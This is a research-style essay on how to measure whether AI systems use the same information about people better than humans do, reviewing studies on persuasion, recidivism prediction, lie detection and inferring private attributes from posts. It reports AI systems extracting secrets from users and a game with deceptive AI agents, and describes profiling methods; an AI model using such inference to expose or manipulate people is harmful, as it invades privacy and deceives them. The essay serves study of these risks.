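# AI's advantage over people in using the same information, and what it means for threat models

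## What does it mean to use the same information better?

Information-use efficiency is the share of the available benefit that a person or system gets from a given set of data. One loan officer may read an application and notice nothing, while a colleague reading the same application sees that the stated salary does not fit the stated job. This efficiency matters for AI safety because AI systems now do many tasks in which knowing about a person helps. They guess facts that people have not disclosed, match anonymous accounts to names, persuade, bargain, and help criminals commit fraud. If a system gets more out of the same records than a person would, whoever holds those records has become more capable without collecting anything new.

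Most of these systems are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which learn to read and write human language from large amounts of text. A single model can read a profile, draw a conclusion from it and write a message based on that conclusion.

### Data, skill and gain

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested human and GPT-4 debaters against strangers online. In some debates, the human and GPT-4 debaters received the same six facts about their opponent: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. In others, neither side knew anything about the other.

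If the model changes more minds, one possible explanation is that it had more data. The experiment's design rules this out, but it is often the right explanation outside the laboratory, where a company's system may have a customer's whole purchase history and a salesperson only a name and a hunch. Another is that the model argues better with anyone, about anything. It would then have more raw skill, which is how well a person or system does a task without special data about the target. A third is that the model gets more out of the six facts. It might see, for instance, that a retired opponent will respond to the case for abolishing the penny differently from a student. It would then have a larger gain from information, which is performance with the data minus performance without it, for the same person or system.

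People often confuse these explanations. In an invented example, the human debater shifts opponents by 4 points without the six facts and 5 with them, while the model shifts them by 8 and 9. AI with personal data beats people with personal data here, but both debaters gain only one point from the data, and the model would still lead by 4 points without it. If the model's figures were 4 and 9 instead, its lead with the facts would be the same, but all of it would come from using the facts better. Experimenters cannot distinguish these two cases with a same-data comparison, in which people and AI receive identical data and do the same task under the same scoring, unless they also run the task without the data.

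Gain is easier to measure than efficiency, because measuring efficiency requires knowing the maximum possible benefit. Classical information theory sets that maximum for an ideal reader with unlimited computing power. By that standard, most encrypted letters are as informative as the plain text, since the ideal reader can try every key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) considers a limited reader instead. It defines the information that data carry about an outcome as how much the data improve a reader's predictions, counting only the prediction methods that reader can use. By this definition, the same file holds different amounts of usable information for different readers. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the same point about science, where a limited observer may be able to extract far less than the data contain. A fair comparison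 of a person with an AI system therefore needs the same maximum for both, which in practice is usually the best performance seen so far.

### Meehl and Simon

Psychologists were comparing how well people and formulas use the same data long before language models. In 1954 Paul Meehl published a book on whether an expert who thinks a case over or a formula that adds up the facts makes better predictions about a person from test scores, life history and interview notes. He found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for including them were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better, according to a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl was cautious about generalizing from this, since nearly all the studies predicted one of only three things: success in training, return to crime, or recovery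 from a major psychosis.

The result held up as the evidence grew. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about equal and 8 favoured the expert. They included a study only if the experts had at least the same data as the formula, and in most cases the experts had more. In one early study, counsellors predicted the grades of new students at Minnesota. The formula used only high-school rank and an aptitude score. The counsellors had both of these, as well as interest and personality tests, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and a personal interview. The extra material gave the counsellors no visible advantage. Their predictions correlated 0.35 with the actual grades for men and 0.69 for women, while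 the formula's correlated 0.45 and 0.70.

A formula can't use a fact it has no variable for, as Meehl himself pointed out. Suppose an equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then someone learns that the professor is in a hip cast with a broken leg. The equation can't take the cast into account, but any person would know that the professor won't go. Grove and Meehl accepted the example but doubted that it justifies relying on expert judgment in general. If experts were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, and they aren't. Unlike Meehl's formulas, a language model reads free text, so it can at least in principle take account of a cast that somebody mentioned in passing.

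Meehl's experts had the data in front of them and combined them badly. The economist Herbert Simon addressed a different problem, data that nobody gets round to reading, in a lecture published in *Computers, communications, and the public interest* (1971), edited by Martin Greenberger. Simon argued that information uses up its readers' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Most of the burden of information therefore falls on whoever has to read it. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's story of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of international news. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the minister and other officials could read any faster.

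Simon thought a computer would ease the shortage of attention only if it took in more information than it put out. By that standard, a machine that reads the dispatches and passes on only the three that matter adds to the supply of attention.

### Finding something out and acting on it

Using data means first extracting a fact from it and then acting on that fact. A debater who works out from an opponent's spelling that she is probably British has extracted a fact, but the fact is useless until it changes an argument. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel as Simon, divided attention into similar stages, as Caulfield records: a person notices something, keeps track of it, interprets it, decides on a response, carries it out and learns from the result. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) describes a similar framework that Jacob Teeny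 and Sandra Matz, who study personalised persuasion, apply to AI. The framework treats gathering information about a person, turning it into a strategy and delivering the message as separate steps.

A system can be good at one stage and bad at the other. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems or the speed of their development, so there are nine pieces of information. The persuader knows all nine, and the target is missing four. The target will switch to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular pieces, but will prefer a different proposal if it learns everything. So the persuader has to choose what to disclose, and the right choice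 depends on what the target already knows and wants. The persuader could see this in one condition and had to ask or infer it in the other.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. OpenAI's model o3 excelled when it could see what the bot knew and wanted, but did no better than chance when it had to find out. People did moderately well in both conditions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) found the same split in an earlier version of the game with an older model, o1-preview. People scored 11% higher than the model when they had to infer the target's preferences, and the model did better when it was given them.

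This is good evidence that a model can do well at one stage and badly at another. It is weaker evidence about current AI, because o3 is an old model and developers may well have fixed its main failing, which was not asking the target for information. The hidden condition also doesn't quite test extraction in the strict sense, because the persuader first had to obtain the data through conversation. When Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with human targets, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders anyway, most clearly when it could see the target's knowledge and preferences. They suspect that much of this advantage came from rhetoric.

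That game involves two kinds of information that are easy to confuse. Information about the target is what a persuader, fraudster or negotiator knows about the person they are trying to influence, such as the target's wishes in the game. Information delivered is the facts and claims they state in the conversation, whoever the listener is, such as what the persuader tells the target about the proposals. An AI debater who cites eleven statistics about hospital waiting times has delivered a lot of information but may know nothing about the listener. If the listener is a nurse and the debater chose the statistics for that reason, it has used both kinds, and the transcript alone will not show how much each contributed.

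### Why people leave data unused

When a person gets less out of some data than an AI system does, it is usually because the person cannot perceive the signal, cannot combine many weak signals, cannot finish the work in the time available, or cannot afford the labour.

The clearest example of a signal that people cannot perceive is the information about a patient's sex in photographs of the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists who look at these photographs can identify the patient's sex no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025). The image-recognition network in that study, trained on about 2,000 photographs, was right 69% of the time. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that an earlier team used about 175,000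 photographs and reached 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on images from an outside source.

Errors in combining information are subtler, because the person sees every piece. Meehl described a study in which skilled readers of case files rated various factors in a client's first interview. A crude formula that combined their ratings predicted the client's later progress fairly well, with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47 cases. The same readers' overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity, and the readers didn't agree with one another. This is partly because people give facts the wrong weights, and partly because they don't apply their weights consistently. In a study that Grove and Meehl discuss, a researcher fitted an equation to each of 29 clinicians' judgments, and every equation produced more accurate diagnoses than the clinician it imitated.

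Lack of time is a different obstacle. Simon described the fast talker whose argument a listener can't answer until the next day, when the flaw becomes obvious. His father's rule was never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. The listener has all the information and ability needed to find the flaw, but not enough time.

As for labour, Salvi and colleagues observe that microtargeting, the personalization of messages for small groups or individuals based on what is known about them, has been hard to scale because profiling people and writing to each of them costs so much. A campaign worker can easily read one voter's record and write one letter in twenty minutes, but doing the same for a million voters would take about 167 years of full-time work.

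Only the failures to perceive and to combine are strictly inabilities. The photograph would look the same to the ophthalmologist after another week, or with a hundred colleagues helping, whereas the listener needs only a day and the campaign only money. Even the failure to combine is only an inability to do it unaided, since a clerk with one of Meehl's formulas combines weak signals perfectly well. And a time limit can be just as binding while it lasts, since a negotiator who thinks of the right reply on the train home has still lost the negotiation. The distinction still matters because it determines what an experiment can detect. If researchers give people an hour and a single target, they remove the limits of time and labour, and may find no AI advantage in a task where AI would change a great deal in practice.

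The reason people could not use the information before also matters for threat models. A threat model describes who could cause harm, with what abilities and resources, and by what steps. One for telephone fraud would cover the gang, the number of callers, the personal data it can buy, and the steps from the call to the bank transfer. If attackers lacked only labour, a rich one such as an intelligence service could already do the work, and cheap AI mainly extends it to attackers with less money. If people cannot perceive the signal at all, even a rich attacker could not have hired someone to do the work before.

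## How can the difference be measured?

To find out whether an AI system gets more out of some data than people do, researchers need four scores: people without the data, people with it, the AI without it and the AI with it. This is a two-by-two design, and the GPT-4 debate experiment has this form. The quantity of interest is the AI's gain from information minus the human gain:

*difference in gains = (AI with data − AI without data) − (people with data − people without data)*

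A positive result means the data helped the AI more than it helped people, and a result of zero means it helped both equally, even if the AI outscored people by a wide margin throughout.

However, this design needs many participants. Each of the four scores carries random error, and the difference in gains combines the error from all of them. For a given number of participants, its standard error is twice that of a plain comparison between AI and people that pools the two data conditions, so researchers need four times as many participants to measure it equally precisely. An experiment large enough to show convincingly that AI outperforms people can easily be too small to show whether the AI uses data better. Finding no significant difference in gains in such an experiment is only weak evidence that the gains are equal.

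### A seller who knows something about the buyer

A gain of 5 points is impressive if the data could have added 6 and poor if they could have added 50. Efficiency takes this into account:

*efficiency = gain from information ÷ best gain the data allow*

Suppose a seller can name one price for an item that costs nothing to supply. The buyer will pay any price up to some value, and the seller knows only that this value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. At a price p, the buyer accepts with probability (100 − p)/100, so the expected profit is p(100 − p)/100. This is highest at a price of 50, where the seller makes a sale half the time and earns 25 on average.

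Now suppose the seller gets records of the buyer's past purchases that reveal the value exactly. An ideal seller charges that value and always makes the sale. The value averages 50, so the expected profit is 50. The records can therefore raise the expected profit by at most 25.

A less able seller with the same records can work out only whether the value is above or below 50. If it is below, the best price is 25, which the buyer accepts half the time, for an expected profit of 12.50. If it is above, the best price is 50, which the buyer always accepts. The two cases are equally likely, so the profit averages 31.25. The gain is 6.25 out of a possible 25, which is an efficiency of 0.25. If the records had contained only enough information to tell which half the value was in, the same seller would have an efficiency of 1.

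A seller can also work out the right half and then set the wrong price.

| What the seller does | Price if value is below 50 | Price if value is above 50 | Expected profit | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the records | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Sets the best price for each half | 25 | 50 | 31.25 | 0.25 |
| Charges the midpoint of each half | 25 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| Only ever raises the price | 50 | 75 | 18.75 | −0.25 |
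| Reads the exact value and charges it | the value | the value | 50 | 1 |

A seller who always charges the midpoint of the possible range gains nothing from the data, despite extracting the same fact as the seller with an efficiency of 0.25. Without data, the midpoint is the ideal price of 50. With data, the seller wins some sales to low-value buyers but loses exactly as much profit by overcharging high-value ones. A seller who raises the price for high-value buyers and never lowers it for low-value ones would have been better off without the records.

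Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of information for decisions in general as the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who has the data, minus that of an ideal decision-maker who knows only the general odds. A real person, however, may do badly even without data. Someone who charges 20 when they know nothing about the buyer earns only 16. If they then learn the buyer's exact value and charge it, they gain 34, an efficiency of 1.36. An efficiency above 1 means that part of the gain came from correcting a bad default. Measuring everyone from the ideal starting point of 25 would avoid efficiencies above 1, but the measure would then include raw skill again. Researchers should therefore report all four scores and not only the ratio.

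Outside invented examples, nobody knows the best possible payoff exactly. Guo and colleagues estimate it by training a prediction algorithm on past cases and choosing the best action given its predictions. To measure how much information a particular person left unused, they compare the best payoff obtainable from the person's decisions alone with the best payoff obtainable from those decisions and the data together. This works because a person's decisions should vary with the facts they use. If adding the data improves the payoff a lot, the person missed a lot of useful information, but a small improvement could mean either that the data were worthless for the task or that the person had already used them.

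### Can more information do harm?

The seller who lost money by having the records could have ignored them. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose anyone who has source A could imitate source B by discarding or randomly garbling some of what A provides. For example, a seller who knows the exact value can ignore everything except which half of the range it is in. Blackwell proved that an ideal decision-maker then does at least as well on average with A as with B, whatever the decision and the payoffs. He also proved the converse, that if A is at least as good as B for every decision, then B must be a garbled version of A. Any data are at least as good as none in this sense, so an ideal decision-maker's gain is never negative.

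The theorem doesn't rank every pair of sources. For example, neither a buyer's age nor her postcode is a garbled version of the other, so which is more useful depends on the decision. If an experiment gives people one kind of data and an AI another, there may be no general answer to which had more information.

Real people can break the pattern because they can't always ignore what they know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that they may misinterpret a signal or give it too much or too little weight. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experimenters varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The portrayal was legally irrelevant but influenced the judges, while GPT-4o disregarded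 it and applied the precedent correctly. If the goal is to apply the law as written, the judges would have done better without that information. People who think mercy is part of a judge's job would score the experiment differently.

Blackwell's theorem also assumes that nobody reacts to what the decision-maker knows. A buyer who finds out that the seller has read her purchase history may refuse to deal. In persuasion or bargaining, more information can therefore hurt even a party who uses it perfectly.

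Finally, Blackwell's ideal decision-maker can carry out any calculation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* drops this assumption, and its formal definition has the same shape as the formula for gain. Let V be the set of prediction methods that a reader can use. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes cost the most. H(Y|X) is the lowest average penalty that any method in V can achieve when predicting an outcome Y from data X, and H(Y|∅) is the lowest it can achieve without the data. The usable information is the difference:

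*usable information from X about Y = H(Y|∅) − H(Y|X)*

Suppose a customer buys when exactly one of two yes-or-no facts about them is true, and each fact is as likely to be true as false. A reader who can only weight each fact and add the weights gets zero usable information, because either fact alone leaves the chance of a purchase at 50%. A reader who can check whether the two facts differ predicts every purchase and gets one bit, the most that a yes-or-no outcome can provide.

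If somebody adds a column that records whether the two facts differ, the limited reader can predict perfectly too. Computation has created usable information, whereas in classical information theory processing can never add information. An AI can help its user in the same way by condensing a long file into one line, even though everything in that line was already in the file.

Usable information is never negative, but only because the definition requires that the reader can always ignore the data, a condition that the judges apparently didn't meet. It therefore describes what a reader could do with the data, which can differ from what people actually do in an experiment. A reader with more methods never predicts worse, with or without the data, but can gain less from having the data. For example, a very capable system may already predict so well without the data that it has little left to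 gain.

Better predictions also don't always lead to better decisions. In an example from Guo and colleagues, getting caught in the rain without an umbrella counts as a loss of 100, and carrying one on a dry day counts as a loss of 50. Leaving the umbrella at home is then best whenever the chance of rain is below one in three. A forecast that separates days with a 10% chance from days with a 25% chance contains usable information, but it never changes the decision, so the gain is zero. An experiment that scores only decisions would wrongly suggest that the forecast contained no information.

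### Predicting who will be arrested again

This problem arose in the best-known experiments that vary how much data people and algorithms receive. These experiments predate today's language models and concern recidivism, which is whether someone with a criminal record will offend again.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared online workers with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, describes the design. Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from a set of 7,214 in Broward County, Florida. Each worker read 50 short profiles, each with seven facts covering the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. The worker predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Twenty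 workers judged each defendant. Individual workers were right 62% of the time on average, with a range of 38% to 80%, and the majority vote of each group of 20 was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time.

COMPAS uses more than a hundred pieces of information, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). People given seven facts were about as accurate, but Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only age and the number of prior convictions. If two facts provide nearly all the accuracy available, the experiment can't show whether people or software would make better use of a more detailed file.

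The size of the gap also depended on the scoring. Bansak reanalysed the same answers, treating the share of workers who predicted reoffending as a probability. If those probabilities were accurate, about 90% of the defendants whom 90% of workers expected to reoffend would have done so. The workers' shares were too extreme, while statistical models that used the same seven facts produced probabilities much closer to what happened. The models' lead over the crowd in simple accuracy was small, and whether it was statistically significant depended on how Bansak modelled the uncertainty.

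*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) then varied the conditions that Dressel and Farid had held fixed. In this study, 645 online participants made 32,250 predictions about people from four datasets, in which 48%, 29%, 11% and 9% of people reoffended. The researchers gave only some participants feedback after each answer. For two of the datasets, some participants saw a streamlined profile with age, gender and number of past arrests, while others saw an enriched one with age, gender and a sentence on each of ten risk factors, such as criminal history, employment and substance use. The researchers also fitted simple statistical models to the same information the participants saw.

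Under the 2018 conditions, Lin and colleagues got nearly the 2018 result. People with feedback were right 64% of the time, COMPAS 65% and the researchers' own model 68%. Without feedback, people's score fell only to 62%. Feedback mattered much more when reoffending was rare. Only 11% of the defendants were later arrested for a violent crime, so someone who predicted that none would be would have been right 89% of the time. COMPAS and the model also scored 89%, while people scored 83% with feedback and only 60% without it. The researchers had repeatedly told all the participants how rare such arrests were, but those without feedback largely failed to use this information and kept predicting too many.

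The enriched profiles hardly improved the accuracy of either the participants or the models. As in the umbrella example, the best yes-or-no answer was almost always no, with or without the extra facts, because very few people in these two datasets had an estimated risk above 50%. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured how well the predictions ranked people, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender received at least as high a risk estimate as a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The models ranked people better with the enriched profiles, while the participants improved little or not at all.

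The difference is clear in the dataset where 9% reoffended. With enriched profiles, the half of the group that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of the actual reoffenders, compared with 50% expected from a random half. The riskiest half contained 74% when ranked by the LSI-R, a standard risk checklist, and 80% when ranked by the researchers' model. Participants had done about as well with the short profiles, so the extra facts hadn't confused them but had barely helped.

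This is good evidence that formulas gained more than people from the same facts about each case, but the reason is less clear. The models had learned from hundreds or thousands of other cases with known outcomes, while participants in the ranking comparison saw no outcomes. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from experience rather than a better way of combining facts. Scientific American reported that researchers who had worked on the 2018 study disputed the result.

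Newer studies have tested language models in place of the formulas. Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo, the same descriptions of 1,000 defendants that the workers had read in 2018. None was more accurate than the majority vote of 20 workers, and all three predicted too much reoffending. On average, the models scored less than 2 points below COMPAS, so they were probably slightly more accurate than the average individual worker.

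Their data also allow a two-by-two comparison of people and models with and without one fact, the defendant's race. Dressel and Farid had run their experiment both ways, and Mallari and colleagues did the same with the models. By Bansak's figures, knowing the race changed the accuracy of the human majority vote from 67.0% to 66.5%. Including it usually made the models somewhat more accurate, but the effect varied by model and by racial group. The models improved more reliably when they were also given the workers' predictions. The workers had made these predictions from the same descriptions, so their processing may have made information in the descriptions usable to the models.

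These models date from 2024, and current ones may well do better. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) asked seven language models to assess rearrest risk from 113 parole hearing transcripts. GPT-5 outperformed a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables each. This is striking because GPT-5 had no special training on arrest outcomes, but it doesn't show greater efficiency. GPT-5 had different and possibly better data, since a transcript can include the sort of rare detail that Meehl's formulas had no variable for. The comparison was also with a statistical model, not with people who had read the transcripts.

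### What a fair comparison needs

People and AI should receive the same case information in the same form, and the same past cases to learn from. Lin and colleagues' models had past cases to learn from, but most of their participants did not. *From Clinical Judgment to Large Language Models* set out to compare 35 physicians with a trained model and with language models on 404 hospital cases under equivalent data conditions. However, the physicians read short case descriptions that GPT-5 had written from the records, while the trained model used the records themselves. Anything GPT-5 left out or made clearer would have affected the physicians but not the trained model.

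Instructions are also part of the information a model receives. Mallari and colleagues found that attaching a photograph to a defendant's description changed the models' predictions, even when the photograph was a blank placeholder. They took this as a sign that the models are fragile, but they had also told the models to act as a judge only in the runs with photographs, and that instruction may have caused some or all of the change. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked recent models to write programs that predict a child's risk of harm if the authorities do not step in. Past interventions had affected the outcomes in the records, and only 23% of the programs dealt with this correctly. When the request explained the intervention and what the predictions were for, nearly all of them did. A low score for an AI may only mean that the researchers left out something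 that any human participant would have known or asked about.

Equal time is harder to define, because a model can read in seconds what takes a person an hour. Researchers can give people unlimited time, which shows what people are able to do, or set a limit that resembles the real task. They should at least report which they chose, but they rarely do. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests for AI systems that read images. Of the 49 that reported a comparison with people, only one stated a time limit.

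People also need a reason to try. Lin and colleagues paid participants $1 plus a bonus of up to $5, depending on how accurate their probabilities were, which averaged about $25 an hour. Even so, only 71% passed both attention checks, and the researchers excluded the rest. Without these checks, they would have counted inattention as a failure to use the data.

The choice of people can change the result as much as the choice of model. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether readers could tell if "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Online workers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right and those who didn't got 69.0%, but a group of local students got 80.8%. An AI that scored 75% would have beaten the online workers and lost to the students. Experts aren't always harder to beat than non-experts. In the war crimes experiment, law students ignored the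 irrelevant portrayal, as GPT-4o did, but professional judges were swayed by it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the AI's.

Even professionals may not work in a study as they normally do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, points out that judges usually work from messy material such as police reports and victim statements rather than a tidy list of risk factors. A tidy list probably makes human judgment look better than it is in practice. But the review also describes a study in which a risk assessment tool used in bail decisions misclassified defendants more often than the judges did.

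A language model also has background knowledge, probably including a lot of criminology, which can raise its score even without the case file. To the extent that this knowledge helps equally with and without the file, it cancels out of the difference in gains. Knowledge that helps the model interpret the file doesn't cancel out, and it shouldn't, since a real user would benefit from it too. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found no such benefit in one test, where a model's predictions of recidivism explained nothing beyond what the variables in the file already explained, although those variables predicted little themselves. A more serious problem is that a model may have seen the test cases. The Broward County data have been public since 2016, so the defendants and their outcomes may be in its training data. Researchers can avoid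 this by using cases newer than the model.

The choice of scale can also create a difference in gains or hide one, as simple accuracy did in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. Suppose that data raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60% and an AI's from 80% to 88%. People gained more in percentage points, 10 against 8. But they cut their errors by a fifth, from 50 to 40 in every hundred answers, while the AI cut its errors by two fifths, from 20 to 12. Both calculations are correct, so researchers who chose between them after seeing the results could pick the winner. They should choose the scale in advance, preferably one that reflects what matters in practice, such as money earned or the number of people correctly identified. The choice matters much less if only one side improves, because no rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order can turn an unchanged score into a gain. Lin and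 colleagues' ranking result comes close to this case, so it is stronger evidence than a difference between two positive gains would be.

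## What can AI learn about a person from data that people miss?

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. People and 35 AI models read the same 5,060 conversations and guessed a hidden fact about a speaker who might be lying. People were right 53% of the time, the best frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) about 57%, and a fine-tuned open-weight model up to 74%. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and fine-tuning means training it further on examples of a particular task.

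The human score suggests that the fact had two equally likely answers. If so, guessing without reading the conversations would be right 50% of the time, and reading them improved people's accuracy by 3 points, the best frontier models' by 7 and the fine-tuned model's by 24. A score of 57% on 5,060 conversations has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the frontier models' lead over people is unlikely to be pure luck. Some of the lead may still be luck, because chance usually inflates the highest of 35 scores.

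No reader can extract a signal that isn't in the text, so the 74% result means the conversations contain enough evidence to get about that many right. If 24 points is the best gain available, people achieved 3 of those 24 points, an efficiency of about 0.13, and the best frontier models achieved 7, or about 0.29. Both efficiencies would be lower if a better reader could beat 74%. The frontier models had the full text but left most of the signal unused, apparently because they relied on the wrong features of the wording or gave them the wrong weight.

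A laboratory that safety-tested only off-the-shelf models would conclude that AI is slightly better than people at judging a person from data. That would underestimate the risk, because someone with a downloadable model and a set of solved examples could get more than three times that advantage.

The comparison is less fair to people than it looks, though. Fine-tuning presumably showed the model many conversations with the right answers, while the human readers had no such training. Training might not have helped them much, since feedback added only 2 points when Lin and colleagues repeated the 2018 recidivism task. But that was a different task, with only 50 cases. The model may also have learned how people lie in this particular game, which may differ from how they lie to a bank.

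### What the unused signal might be

The pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026), in *Lie detection and language models*, examined what a model picks up when it beats people at a task like this. The data came from Miami University, where researchers had filmed 80 people talking about acquaintances. Each person made four statements: a true and a false claim to like someone, and a true and a false claim to dislike someone. People who watched the videos and guessed which statements were true were right 51.8% of the time; chance would be 50%.

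Philosophy bear used only the transcripts. A small open-weight model, Ministral-3-8B, processed each one, and a simple statistical formula predicted honesty from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The formula classified 238 of 318 statements correctly (74.8%), none of which had been used to fit it. The method did better at picking the lie out of two statements by the same speaker, both friendly or both hostile, getting 139 of 159 pairs right (87.4%). ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a model at least a hundred times larger, got 110 pairs right (69.2%) when Philosophy bear simply asked it to pick the lie. As in the AISI game, a small model with task-specific training used much more of the signal than a capable general model did.

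However, the formula was probably detecting the speaker's real feelings rather than lying itself. Someone who falsely claims to like a colleague dislikes her, and some of that dislike gets into the wording, so a formula that detects dislike can identify the false claim. Philosophy bear found evidence for this in the activations. The pattern that distinguished true from false friendly statements had no positive correlation with the one that distinguished true from false hostile statements, and the correlation may even have been slightly negative. Signs of lying itself should have been similar in both. The method would therefore be of little use for catching someone who lies about where he was, but an employer could use it to find out which staff secretly despise their manager.

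The viewers and the formula also had different data. The viewers had more information about each case, since they could see and hear the speaker, while the formula had a set of other statements with the answers attached.

*RogueAI* (2026) found a similar gap when the possible liar was a machine. In its game, players question two AI agents for a limited number of turns and try to work out which is deceptive. People succeeded 56.6% of the time and a simple statistical model 75.6%. It seems fairly common for text to contain signs of deception that ordinary readers don't use but even a crude trained method can use.

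An AI that takes part in the conversation can also ask for information. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on AISI's research, Gausen described deception games with 16,000 people who had an incentive to withhold information from AI partners. Gausen called AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets from users. By contrast, o3 hardly asked its targets anything in the policy game. But getting a secret out of someone takes charm and good questions as well as careful reading, so this result can't show that the systems made better use of what people told them.

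### Friends and Facebook Likes

Attribute inference, working out an undisclosed fact about a person from other data, is older than language models. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), by Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, is the best-known study comparing it with human judgment. Facebook users filled in a 100-question personality test. A statistical model estimated their results from the pages they had "liked", and a friend of each user filled in a ten-question version about them. The model's estimates correlated 0.56 with the users' own results, and the friends' estimates correlated 0.49. The model needed about 10 Likes to outperform a work colleague, 70 to outperform a friend or flatmate, 150 to outperform a relative and 300 to outperform a husband or wife.

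The friends and the model used almost entirely different information, so this result doesn't prove that a computer knows you better than your friends do, though people often cite it as proof. The friends answered from memory. They might have known about a divorce or a bad temper that no Like records, but nobody gave them the list of Likes. The model had that list, along with the Likes and test results of thousands of other users, from which it had learned which pages go with which personalities. People also have limited patience for questionnaires, so the friends answered only ten questions, which measure personality more roughly than a hundred would.

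The scoring also favoured the model. Judgements counted as accurate if they matched what users had said about themselves, which is what the researchers had fitted the model to predict. A wife who correctly thought her husband less agreeable than he believed he was would be marked as less accurate. The study is good evidence that a list of Likes contains a lot of information about how people see themselves, but it didn't test whether a spouse would learn less from the same list.

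### Reading personal facts from posts

The 2015 model needed thousands of labelled examples. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) showed that general-purpose language models could infer personal attributes without any. The researchers gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, including location, age, income and relationship status. In one of their examples, a writer complains about waiting on the way to work for a hook turn, a right turn from the left-hand lane that drivers associate with Melbourne. GPT-4's first guess for an attribute was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. They estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as human labour and took 1/240 of the time.

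This comparison could not show GPT-4 outperforming people, because it treated people's answers as correct. Human labellers read the same profiles and recorded what they could infer, and GPT-4's accuracy was its agreement with the labels they felt reasonably sure of. If a labeller confidently but wrongly concluded that a user lived in Leeds and GPT-4 correctly said Bradford, GPT-4 would be marked wrong. Attributes that no labeller could infer were not counted, which excluded the cases where a model could have inferred more than people did. The labellers also had more information, because they could see which forums the comments came from and search the web, while the models had only the comments.

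The 2023 result is strong evidence that AI made this kind of reading cheap, but it provides no evidence that AI learned more from the text than a patient person with a search engine. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the 85% is best read as a historical minimum.

*Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used invented social media users, so the correct answers were set before anyone read the posts. Its test, PRISM, contains more than 500 fictional profiles. A language model made up 12 attributes for each user, including health, religion, income and shopping habits, and other models wrote posts and generated pictures to match. Six models, including versions of Gemini, GPT and Grok, then tried to infer the attributes, and two judge models scored each guess from 0 to 100.

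Pictures helped the models a great deal with some attributes. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 1.28 for physical appearance with text alone and 33.93 with text and images. Several models scored above 95 for sex with images, and Gemini reached 99.82. Li and colleagues also report that the models were faster and significantly more accurate than people at the task.

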